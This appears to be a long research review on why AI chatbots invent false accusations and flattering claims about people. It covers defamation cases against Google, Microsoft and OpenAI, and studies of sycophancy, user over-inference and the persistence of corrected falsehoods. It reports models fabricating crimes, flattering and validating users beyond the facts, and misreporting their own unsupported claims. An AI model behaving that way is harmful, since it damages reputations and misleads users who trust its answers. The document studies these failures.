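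While in prison for a drug offence, the American James Keene befriended the suspected serial killer Larry Hall for the FBI, a story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*. Hall is serving a life sentence for kidnapping at a prison in Butner, North Carolina, and Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews attributed that sentence to him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his complaint. According to the complaint, Google stated in May 2025 that Keene was serving life for murdering three women, and in June 2026 an Overview placed him in Butner. Another answer allegedly cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, though according to the complaint the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. When asked about Keene's net worth, Google allegedly replied that the name referred to a criminal.

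If the complaint is accurate, the mention of Butner is strong evidence of association, because it is a specific fact about Hall attached to Keene's name. Keene says that Google also called him a drug "kingpin" and a gun dealer, and that he was neither, but these claims look more like exaggeration. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) separates cases in which a model overstates real allegations from those in which it merges two people or invents the whole story. Keene's complaint seems to describe both overstatement and merging.

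In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's case go ahead. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), a legal news summary, Google had argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact because the disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking them as fact. The parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, so Durkin found he could not dismiss the case on that basis. He also treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice. The ruling does not establish that the Overviews were false or explain what caused them. Keene says Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" by its AI, so the company may not have known the cause either. He filed an amended complaint in October, and Bot Mutiny had found no response from Google by mid-month.

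Copilot and AI Overviews both answer questions using web pages they retrieve, so the mix-ups could have happened while the systems were summarising those pages. The early version of ChatGPT that produced the accusation against Hood had only its training to draw on. Better sources might correct an error that comes from training, but Copilot could have retrieved Bernklau's own accurate articles and still got his role in them wrong.

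Association can transfer praise as well. Charlene Li, who co-wrote Bernoff's bestseller, has an MBA from Harvard Business School and an undergraduate degree from Harvard, and ChatGPT said Bernoff did too. He could not tell whether the invented degrees came from hers or from the typical profile of a business author. A shared name can have the opposite effect. Jeffery Battle sued over a Bing summary, quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, that used the word "However" to move from his career to his namesake's prison sentence. Association may explain where an invention comes from, but whether it is flattering depends on whose facts the model uses.

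The evidence for association consists of individual cases, and nobody appears to have checked how often models describe court reporters correctly.

### What the question asks for

Jonathan Turley's case does not fit the association explanation well. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, another law professor, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools. Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) reports that Volokh requested at least five examples with quotations from newspapers. One example was an allegation of harassment by Turley on a trip to Alaska with students. In Fox News' *AI falsely accuses professor of sexual harassment, highlighting disinformation dangers*, Turley says that the trip never took place, that ChatGPT made up the Washington Post article it cited, and that three of the five stories were clearly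 false.

Volokh's request implied that at least five documented cases existed. A model that could recall only two would need three more to complete the list, and the name of a well-known law professor is a likely way to continue a sentence about a law professor. Because he also asked for quotations, the model needed an article to quote. Turley's name appears near reports of wrongdoing because he often comments on scandals in the press, but the same is true of many well-known law professors, so this does not explain why ChatGPT named him in particular.

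The College Fix later asked ChatGPT the same question and again received five examples of professors accused of harassment. This suggests that the prompt reliably produces accusations, but without a more neutral prompt for comparison, it doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

A question can suggest guilt even if the user suspects nothing. In the Munich case about two publishers, the false claims appeared when people searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The AI Overview had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. The added word and the mix-up probably both contributed to the false claims.

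The best-known false accusations differ in whether the accused person had a real connection to the wrongdoing and whether the question mentioned it.

| Subject | False accusation | Real connection | Did the question mention wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernklau | Child abuse and other crimes | Reported on the trials | No |
| Hood | Bribery | Exposed it | Yes |
| Keene | Three murders | Informed on a suspected killer | No, when it was about his net worth |
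| Turley | Sexual harassment | None known | Yes |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Murder of his sons | None known | No |

Holmen's case fits neither explanation. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and nothing suggests that his name had appeared in crime reports. The text ChatGPT learned from might still be responsible. A private person seldom has a biography online, and newspaper stories that name such a person along with his home town and children are often about a crime or an accident. For someone like Holmen, a crime could be a more typical continuation than a prize. But this explanation came after the fact, and nobody has tested it.

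Researchers have shown that a prompt's wording affects how much a model invents. In Takano's study of résumés, adding one instruction removed most of the unsupported claims. A researcher could test whether wording also makes the inventions more flattering or more damaging by asking a model a neutral question about each person, a question about their achievements, and a question about any misconduct.

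### What later training holds back

The fourth possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers reward answers that people like, which favours agreeable ones, and they also train models not to defame anyone. If a model would otherwise produce false awards and false accusations equally often, safeguards that blocked 80% of the accusations but none of the awards would leave users seeing five false awards for every false accusation.

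The reasons for this difference are also mostly inferred. Chang and colleagues found that models agreed with false praise of world leaders more readily than with false attacks. They attributed this to safety restrictions but did not test the same models without them. Apertus refused more often as its training progressed, which shows that a model can become more cautious, but it was not tested on praise versus blame. Rozado used the right design, comparing base models with finished ones, but he measured their tone towards politicians rather than the accuracy of their claims.

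Safeguards can also hide an error without removing its cause. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, Copilot stopped producing accusations against Bernklau, but heise online reports that the same accusations returned within days. 404 Media found that ChatGPT later stopped working when asked about Turley. Blocking a name this way also prevents researchers from checking whether the original error remains.

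### When a familiar name switches off refusal

None of these causes explains why a model answers at all instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Researchers have studied that question by experiment, not just inference, changing a model's internal activity and observing the effect on its answers.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma models with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual signals. Some signals were active for athletes, films, cities and songs the model knew about, and others for ones it didn't. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" signal, the chat version of the model declined more questions, including some about things it knew. When they strengthened a "known" signal, it answered questions about things it didn't know and made up the details. They had found these signals in the model as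 it was before chat training, so that training probably used a distinction the model could already make.

Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model's signals for declining to answer are active by default, and recognising a name suppresses them. The researchers made up a name, Michael Batkin, and asked Claude which sport he plays. Claude declined to answer, but when they artificially activated the signals for a known answer, it replied that he plays chess.

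The same thing can happen without interference when a name is familiar but the facts are not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that three other people had written. The researchers suggest that it recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off the default refusal, and then guessed a plausible title. Recognising the name would explain why Claude answered, but not why the fabrication flattered him. The guess was flattering because a request for a paper by an AI researcher can hardly produce an accusation.

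More recently, Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested what models do with a famous name when the text says little about the person. They gave 995 celebrities' names to ordinary people in short invented texts, and asked three models for each person's occupation, age and country, using only the text. One text said only that the person had joined a choir, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than when the same text used a made-up name. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. The effect appeared only with names the model recognised.

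Of these unsupported answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity. The model was therefore recalling real facts but applying them to the wrong person, much as Bing did with the two Battles. When the text stated a different occupation or age, none of the three models replaced it with the celebrity's. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the rate of unsupported ones by 12.4 points, and threatening to remove inaccurate annotators raised it by 8.7. Both results support the idea that the wording of a request affects whether a model fills a gap.

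Wang and Song also found a small flattering effect. When a job applicant's profile contained little except hobbies, a famous name raised the leadership rating by 0.22 points out of ten in one model and 0.28 in another. But about three quarters of the celebrities came from film, television, sport or music, and a notorious criminal's name might well lower the rating.

### Who should attract which kind of error

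These explanations lead to predictions that researchers could test. A model should usually decline to answer if it doesn't recognise a name, and should mostly get the facts right if its training data covers the person well. Inventions should therefore be most common for people in between, whose names the model recognises but about whom it has learned little. Among these people, flattering errors should be concentrated on obscure professionals, whose biographies resemble those of prizewinners, and damaging errors on people named in reports of wrongdoing, even if they were only witnesses, lawyers or journalists.

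Most of the known cases fit the prediction. The errors about Bernoff and Martin Monperrus fit the first half, and those about Bernklau, Hood and Keene fit the second. But these cases helped suggest the explanations, so they aren't an independent test of them. Holmen's case counts against the second half.

A fairer test would compare court reporters with sports reporters from the same newspapers, matched for how often their names appear online. Each explanation predicts a different result when a researcher asks a model who these reporters are.

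| Main cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Typical biographies | Both groups receive mostly false honours, in similar numbers |
| Association with crimes | Court reporters receive more false accusations |
| Wording of the question | Accusations are rare in both groups until the question mentions misconduct |
| Safeguards | A base model makes more false accusations than the finished chatbot |

More than one of these results could occur, since the causes can work together. Running the test with and without web search would also show whether the association comes from training or from misreading retrieved pages.

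If models falsely accused court reporters in five out of 1,000 answers and sports reporters in one, the test would need about 3,000 answers for each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those answers would have to cover hundreds of reporters, because a model that has confused one journalist with a defendant may repeat the mistake in every answer about that journalist.

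## What models invent when people ask about themselves

Josh Bernoff and Martin Monperrus asked chatbots about themselves using prompts anyone could have typed, "Who is Josh Bernoff?" and "biography of Martin Monperrus". Unless a chatbot had access to the user's name, nothing indicated that the user was also the subject. The honours the chatbots invented for Bernoff and Monperrus are therefore weak evidence that models flatter the people they talk to.

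Suppose Helen Marsh writes to a chatbot, "I'm Helen Marsh and I teach chemistry. I shouted at a pupil for being late, and I think I was right. Please write a profile of me for the school website." The chatbot might call her an inspiring teacher, tell her she was right to shout, and add to the profile that she has won Teacher of the Year. The praise and the agreement can each be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user beyond what the facts warrant. The award is a fabrication, and it could appear in a profile that is otherwise dry.

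Researchers have studied praise and agreement far more than invented facts about the user, and findings about one may not apply to the others.

### Praise and agreement inside a model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether praise and agreement come from the same mechanism. The researchers gave open models simple sums and factual questions that the models had been shown to answer correctly, along with a user's claim about the answer. Agreement is sycophantic if a model that normally answers 6 to 18 − 12 answers 5 because the user believes it is 5. It is genuine if the user says 6 and the model does too. The researchers also added praise such as "You are fantastic" to some of the answers, whether or not the user was right.

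Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over answers that showed a behaviour, and subtracted the average over answers that did not:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here *h(x)* is the list of numbers for answer *x*, *D<sup>+</sup>* is the set of answers with the behaviour, and *D<sup>−</sup>* is the set without it. The result, *w*, is a direction in the model's internal activity. If the model uses that direction, adding a multiple of *w* while it writes should increase the behaviour, and subtracting one should reduce it.

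In the early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25, the similarity fell to about 0.07. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. When the researchers strengthened or weakened one behaviour, the other two barely changed. The pattern was similar in two smaller models.

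A developer could therefore stop a chatbot from gushing over Marsh without stopping it from endorsing her shouting. The experiment included no invented facts about the user, so it is unknown whether these have a direction of their own. The researchers also wrote the praise themselves and did not separate deserved praise from undeserved.

*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) does make that separation. Depending on the model, between 5.6% and 12.1% of praise for the user's ability was excessive, compared with 4.2% to 5.0% of praise for achievements. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to a user's message, Claude praised slightly less often, but more of its answers contained excessive praise. Excessive praise for achievements comes closest to a false award, but it overrates something the user did rather than making it up.

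### Profiles built from three facts

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026), published in August, presents MirageBench, the largest study of invented claims about users. The researchers wrote or collected profiles of 150 imaginary users, each with 15 attributes, and told the models only three facts about each user. One user, Alex Chen, is an introverted software engineer who cooks Italian food and reads science fiction. The models were told only that Alex works at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat called Pixel that knocked over a cup of coffee.

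Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each user, such as writing a dating profile or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the answers into 143,616 claims about the users and gave each claim one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates a revealed fact | Someone who went climbing and loved it enjoys climbing |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Someone watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
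| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | A software engineer's home has a modern design |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | A climber with a cat wants to meet someone adventurous |

Sun and colleagues call the last two categories over-inference, meaning claims that go beyond what the user has revealed. Over-inferences made up 41.6% of the models' claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. About three quarters of these over-inferences had no basis at all, and the rest were stereotypes. The models over-inferred less about users who defied expectations (37.0%), such as a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights, than about users who fitted a stereotype (44.8%).

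The task mattered more than the model.

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Recommendation letter | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
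| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

(The abstract gives the top of this range as 59%.) A model can choose a chalk bag for a climber without inventing anything, but it can tell almost nothing about someone's furniture from three facts about their work, climbing and cat. Letters had the largest share of fabricated claims because they are supposed to describe achievements. The request also told the model to make the letter convincing.

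A claim counts as fabricated if the three facts don't support it, even if the user's full profile shows that it is true, so these percentages are not error rates. Claims that the request itself makes obvious can also count as fabricated. When a user asked for a weekend itinerary, the statement that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned travel. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes their figure an upper bound for such tasks.

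The judge separately checked each claim against the full profile, but the over-inference rates don't reflect that check. When the researchers asked models directly to list what they could infer about a user, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. Sun and colleagues take the contrast with 41.6% as a sign that models can identify unwarranted claims but make them anyway. But the two figures measure different things, since an unsupported claim can be correct, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

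To test the judge, a person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its answers, 100 from each of the judge's categories. They agreed on 89.8% of them. With four equally common labels, random labelling would produce 25% agreement, and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.898 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.86$$

On the simpler question of whether a claim was over-inference, the judge and the human checker agreed 95% of the time, for a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). This is good evidence that the judge applied the rules as a careful reader would. But only one person checked the judge, so nobody knows how often two people would agree.

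The models were much worse at judging themselves. After each task, the model labelled the claims in its own answer. Qwen3-8B reported the least over-inference of any model, 13.0%, but had the most according to the judge. Kimi-K2.5 reported the most, 58.2%, but its actual rate of 43.1% was close to average. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.06, so the self-reports may be useless for ranking models rather than tending to reverse the order.

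The self-reports were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one of a model's worse answers was paired with one of its better ones, its self-reports identified the worse one between 58% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. A developer could therefore use them to decide which of a chatbot's answers to check first, but not to choose between chatbots.

MirageBench's labels record whether a claim has support, not whether it is flattering or damaging, so a made-up promotion and a made-up bad temper would count equally. The published examples suggest that many of the fabrications are flattering or neutral. Letters credited users with "exceptional leadership" and with mentoring junior colleagues, while descriptions of homes added warm lighting and a few plants. The question about stress could have produced less welcome claims, since it invites guesses about a user's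 weaknesses.

Sorting the existing claims by how flattering or damaging they are would be an easy way to find out. The judge labelled nearly 11,000 claims as fabricated in the letters alone. But the users are imaginary and the models had only three harmless facts about them, so even sorting every claim would reveal little about the risk that a model would invent a criminal conviction for someone like Marsh.

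### Protecting the user's self-image

Research on flattery offers a better way to test whether it matters who is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2026) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants others to accept. A chatbot can protect a user's face by offering comfort, avoiding blunt advice or accepting the user's account of events without question. The study compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models comforted or validated the user in 72% of their answers, compared with 22% for the humans. They accepted the user's framing in 88% of their answers, compared with 60% for the humans.

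A model might validate more people than Reddit does because it applies gentler standards to everyone or because it sides with whoever is asking. To separate these explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o retell 1,591 Reddit posts about quarrels from the other person's side, using only posts where readers had sided with the writer. They then asked each model to judge both versions. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the quarrels. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

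Even this does not prove that the models were siding with the user, because each version presents events from one person's point of view, and a model might clear whoever seems more sympathetic. In another test, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so the user was no longer part of the story.

| Model | Cleared both people: first person | Cleared both people: third person | Validated both people: first person | Validated both people: third person |
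|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 35% | 69% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 68% | 57% | 4% |

The comforting language depended heavily on whether the user was in the story, but the verdicts hardly changed. Most of these two models' double verdicts therefore probably came from how the story was told in each version.

Opinions about facts may work differently. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a test that attributes the same opinion either to the user or to a professor the user mentions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research of this kind and reports that models defer to an opinion more often when it is in the first person.

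Invented awards may depend on who is asking, as comforting language does, in which case Marsh will get more false honours when she asks for her own biography than when a stranger does. They may instead follow the same pattern as the verdicts, and her biography will then contain much the same errors whoever asks.

### What validation does to people

Marsh can usually spot a false award in her own profile, but she may not want to correct it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on validation, with 2,405 Americans in total, that suggest how people respond to answers that please them.

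In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either validating or critical.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the validating chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 2.04 and 1.45 points in the first experiment. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been validated.

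Participants also rated the validating answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling them that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not significantly change the effect of validation on how right they felt.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare validation only with criticism, and part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The participants were also judging their own conduct, which is harder to check than a prize, so they were probably easier to persuade than Marsh would be about an award she had never heard of.

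Vaguer claims might be more persuasive. A profile might say that Marsh's pupils get better results than those at nearby schools, which she may half believe already. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that information shaped by a user's hypothesis made people more confident in that hypothesis without bringing them closer to the truth. If users rate pleasing answers higher, their ratings will undercount flattering errors, much as complaints do.

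### Memory and long conversations

Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, which gives them more material for flattery. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on Reddit quarrels, with and without a participant's history, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing.

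A short profile based on the history increased this agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but also 15% more agreeable when given synthetic conversations unrelated to any participant. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any conversation in context, rather than from information about the user.

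*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted agreement as inappropriate only when a user's claim called for correction or qualification, since users may be right. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for particular imaginary users. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different imaginary user also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the increase. Context that suggests a particular user seems to matter, even when it is the wrong user.

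Models can also store inventions in memory. In a small part of the MirageBench study, models updated their notes on two imaginary users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. The growth is partly explained by the instructions, which were to keep old entries unless a new message contradicted them. But GPT-5.5 also kept "urban professional lifestyle" in its notes on one user after that user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

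If a chatbot recorded in its notes that Marsh had won an award, it could assume in a later conversation that she had told it so. It could then include the award in a job application without inventing anything new. Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each stored claim as stated, inferred or unsupported, so that the model can avoid treating guesses as facts. They did not test whether this works, or whether flattering notes last longer than unflattering ones.

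### Flattery and untruth in the same answers

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, June 2026) audited Google's Gemini models for a link between pleasing the user and getting things wrong. Keough collected 8,830 responses from eight versions of Gemini to 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy and for untruthfulness, with 5 the worst. The correlation between the two scores was 0.40 overall. It rose from 0.30 for the 2.0 generation to 0.41 for 2.5 and 0.50 for 3.0.

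The correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness is partly built into the scoring, so it isn't direct evidence that flattering answers contain more fabrications. An answer could get the worst score for untruthfulness either by inventing facts or by agreeing with the user's mistakes, and the worst sycophancy score was defined as enthusiastically endorsing a false premise. A model that agreed that 18 − 12 is 5 would do badly on both scales without having made anything up about anyone.

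The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested. Five people checked 73 of the responses, but one was Keough and three were relatives. A second judge from another company, DeepSeek V3, scored the responses slightly lower on average, so the Gemini judge does not seem to have scored Gemini models leniently.

Prompts in which users demanded praise for their intellect or abilities produced the highest average sycophancy score of the seven types, 3.27. An instruction to put truth above agreement reduced that score to 1.28, and worked better than an elaborate checklist in seven of the eight versions.

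*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models from several developers for agreement and flattery, and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Without extra instructions, the Gemini 2.5 models scored worse than the 2.0 models, but the 3.0 models improved.

### Where in training sycophancy arises

Two papers from late 2026 suggest that preference training, the usual explanation for why models flatter people, is at most part of the cause. In this late stage of training, a model learns to produce the kinds of answers that people chose over alternatives, so if people choose flattering answers, the model learns to flatter.

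In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three existing benchmarks to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of questions with good answers, comes before preference training. By the end of fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

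Fine-tuning affected different kinds of sycophancy in opposite ways. OLMo 3's sycophancy score on the ELEPHANT tests rose from 52.9% to 83.9%, and the other two models' scores also rose sharply. But all three models became less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, with OLMo 3's rate falling from 78.4% to 60.5%. This fits the finding that praise and agreement are separate inside a model. The scores from before fine-tuning are less reliable because the models often wrote incoherent answers at that stage, which the researchers had to filter out.

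Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human choices between answers. In each, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, though only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, people on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited from five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

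The Meta researchers also trained a small model using an automated judge instead of human choices. When they told the judge to emphasise values such as empathy and supportiveness, the model's inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when they told it to play those values down. A developer could therefore increase sycophancy by accident with a reasonable-sounding instruction.

In the best-known case of sycophancy in a released product, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after public concern about how much it flattered users. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, cites this as a problem that went unnoticed until after release. Withdrawing the update did not remove the underlying tendency, which was already present in earlier versions. The ELEPHANT tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and it validated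 people asking for advice 56 percentage points more often than human advisers did.

None of these training studies counted invented facts about the user. Running the MirageBench tasks on the same three open models after each training stage would show whether over-inference appears at the same time as flattery or already exists before helpfulness training.

### One person, three askers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have compared the false claims a model makes about the same real person when different people ask. A researcher could test this fairly simply by giving the model the same information about the person each time and changing only who is asking.

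| Asker | Request |
|---|---|
| Stranger | Helen Marsh teaches chemistry at Northfield School. Write a short biography of her. |
| Subject | I'm Helen Marsh and I teach chemistry at Northfield School. Write a short biography of me. |
| Critic | Helen Marsh teaches chemistry at Northfield School, and I can't stand her. Write a short biography of her. |

The critic should express dislike without accusing Marsh of anything. If the critic mentioned stolen money, a false theft conviction might come from that wording rather than from a tendency to please hostile users.

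The subjects would have to be volunteers, because only they can say whether many of the claims about them are true. They should be people like Monperrus, whom models are known to get wrong. Each subject would check a shuffled list of claims without knowing which request had produced them. Other raters would label every false claim as flattering, damaging or neutral. Before the raters saw a claim, someone would have to change wording such as "you have won" to "she has won", so that it didn't reveal who had asked.

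Imagine that 100 answers to each asker contained these false claims:

| Asker | Flattering | Damaging | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 40 | 2 | 90 |
| Subject | 60 | 1 | 90 |
| Critic | 30 | 6 | 90 |

Here the model invented 50% more praise for the subject than for the stranger, and three times as many accusations for the critic. That would be strong evidence that sycophancy affects facts as well as tone. If the three rows were alike, the conventions of biographies would better explain the false praise, and making a model less sycophantic would probably not reduce it.

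Refusals could distort the comparison. A model that protects private people may decline to describe Marsh to a stranger but write about her when she is the one asking. It would then give her more false claims because it answers her more often. The researcher should therefore report the number of false claims both per request and per biography written.

Warmth could also distort the comparison. "Write a biography of me" may prompt a friendlier text than "Write a biography of her", whoever the user is. A fourth asker, a friend who says how much they admire Marsh, would help test this. If the model invented as many awards for Marsh when the friend asked as when Marsh did, it would be responding to the asker's positive attitude rather than to the asker being the subject.

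With 200 volunteers and ten answers about each volunteer for each of the original three askers, the researcher would have 6,000 biographies. That should be enough to detect a moderate change in false praise. A change in accusations would be harder to detect. If only 1% of biographies contained one, each asker would receive about 20. The experiment might detect a doubling of that rate, but, as in the proposed test on court reporters, those 20 could concern only a handful of people.

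The first run should use new conversations without memory or web search, so that nothing else reveals who is asking. A second run could use memory, after each volunteer has used the chatbot for a few weeks. The stranger's request would then need to come from someone else's account, because the memory stored on Marsh's account would identify her as the user in all three requests.

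## How long false praise and false blame last after correction

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" when a falsehood goes on affecting people's judgments after they learn that it is false. For example, a head teacher might read in a chatbot's answer that a woman has a theft conviction, then learn from a records check that she has none. He stops believing the claim, but he may still think less of her than if he had never read it. If the effect is larger for blame than for praise, corrections will undo less of the harm from false accusations than of the benefit from false praise.

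### Accusations against politicians

Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, reported three experiments in which negative claims about politicians continued to affect people's opinions of them after being corrected. Thorson and Stohler (2018), in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace*, describe one of these experiments. One group read a news article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction, a second read the article without the correction, and a third saw neither. The correction removed people's belief in the claim, but the group that read it still rated the candidate lower than the group that never saw the claim. Thorson found that the effect lasted even when the correction came immediately.

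Her doctoral thesis, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways this can happen. The accusation may make a stronger impression than its correction, largely without the reader noticing. Or the reader may accept that the claim is false but think that the accusation makes other bad things about the candidate more likely to be true. The second was more common when the claim fitted the reader's political views.

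*Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 437 Americans and a repeat with 517 more. Each participant saw two mock social media posts about each of 27 fictional candidates. For a third of the candidates, the first post made an accusation, such as bribery or sexual harassment. The second post, which appeared to come from a reputable news outlet, refuted the accusation and explained how it had arisen. For another third, neither post contained an accusation.

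Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than those nobody had accused, by 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. About half an hour later, the gap was 0.27 in both. It was still 0.27 among the 402 people who returned two days later. The posts gave few clues to a candidate's party, so hostility towards the opposing party probably doesn't explain the result.

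Forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain it either. The ratings showed the same effect when Cohen and colleagues counted only candidates whose posts the participant later recognised correctly. After two days, though, people remembered accusations, but not refutations, better than comparable neutral posts. Over several months, readers might therefore remember the accusation against Marsh longer than they remember that Marsh was cleared, but a two-day experiment cannot show this.

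### Accusations against ordinary people

The results are less consistent for people who aren't politicians. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with about 300 Americans each. Participants read 27 short statements about a man called John, mostly dull ones such as that he sings in the car. For two thirds of them, one statement described something immoral, and half of that group later read a retraction. Everyone then rated how likeable John was.

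The immoral act was different in each experiment. In one, John kicked his dog hard in the head. Retracting this claim removed about four fifths of the damage to his likeability, and the remaining fifth was unlikely to be due to chance. In another, he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and in the third he cut down his neighbours' chestnut tree. After those two claims were retracted, his ratings did not differ significantly from those of a John who had done nothing wrong.

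The combined result of the three experiments was compatible with both no lasting effect and a modest one. Before any retraction, the claim about the dog did about twice as much damage as either of the others. If a correction leaves a fixed share of the damage, the remainder would be easiest to detect for the most damaging claim. The results for the dog and the affair fit this explanation, but the claim about the tree had no measurable effect after retraction.

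The same group's earlier *Does Mud Really Stick?* (2024) found no lasting effect in four experiments. Participants rated John repeatedly as they read, which may have drawn their attention to the latest information, including the retraction. Mickelberg and colleagues also describe a study in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to count against someone after a clear retraction. They suggest its effect was harder to undo because the diagnosis fitted an existing prejudice. A criminal conviction also carries a stigma, so a false report of one may be more like the diagnosis than the tree.

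Experiments on politicians may therefore exaggerate how long an accusation would affect Marsh. A review of 65 studies with 23,604 participants found that corrections usually work, but less well for political misinformation than for health misinformation (reported in PsyPost, 2018). Cohen and colleagues think their participants may have given each correction less attention because they were judging so many candidates. The same could be true of an employer with many applications to read.

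People's reports may also miss part of the effect. In *You never get a second chance to make a first implicit impression*, participants formed an impression of a man based on his social group, and some later learned that he belonged to a different one. Those participants corrected the impression they reported, but their implicit impressions, which researchers measure indirectly, still reflected their first belief. A head teacher might therefore sincerely say that he holds nothing against Marsh and still be a little cooler towards her at the interview.

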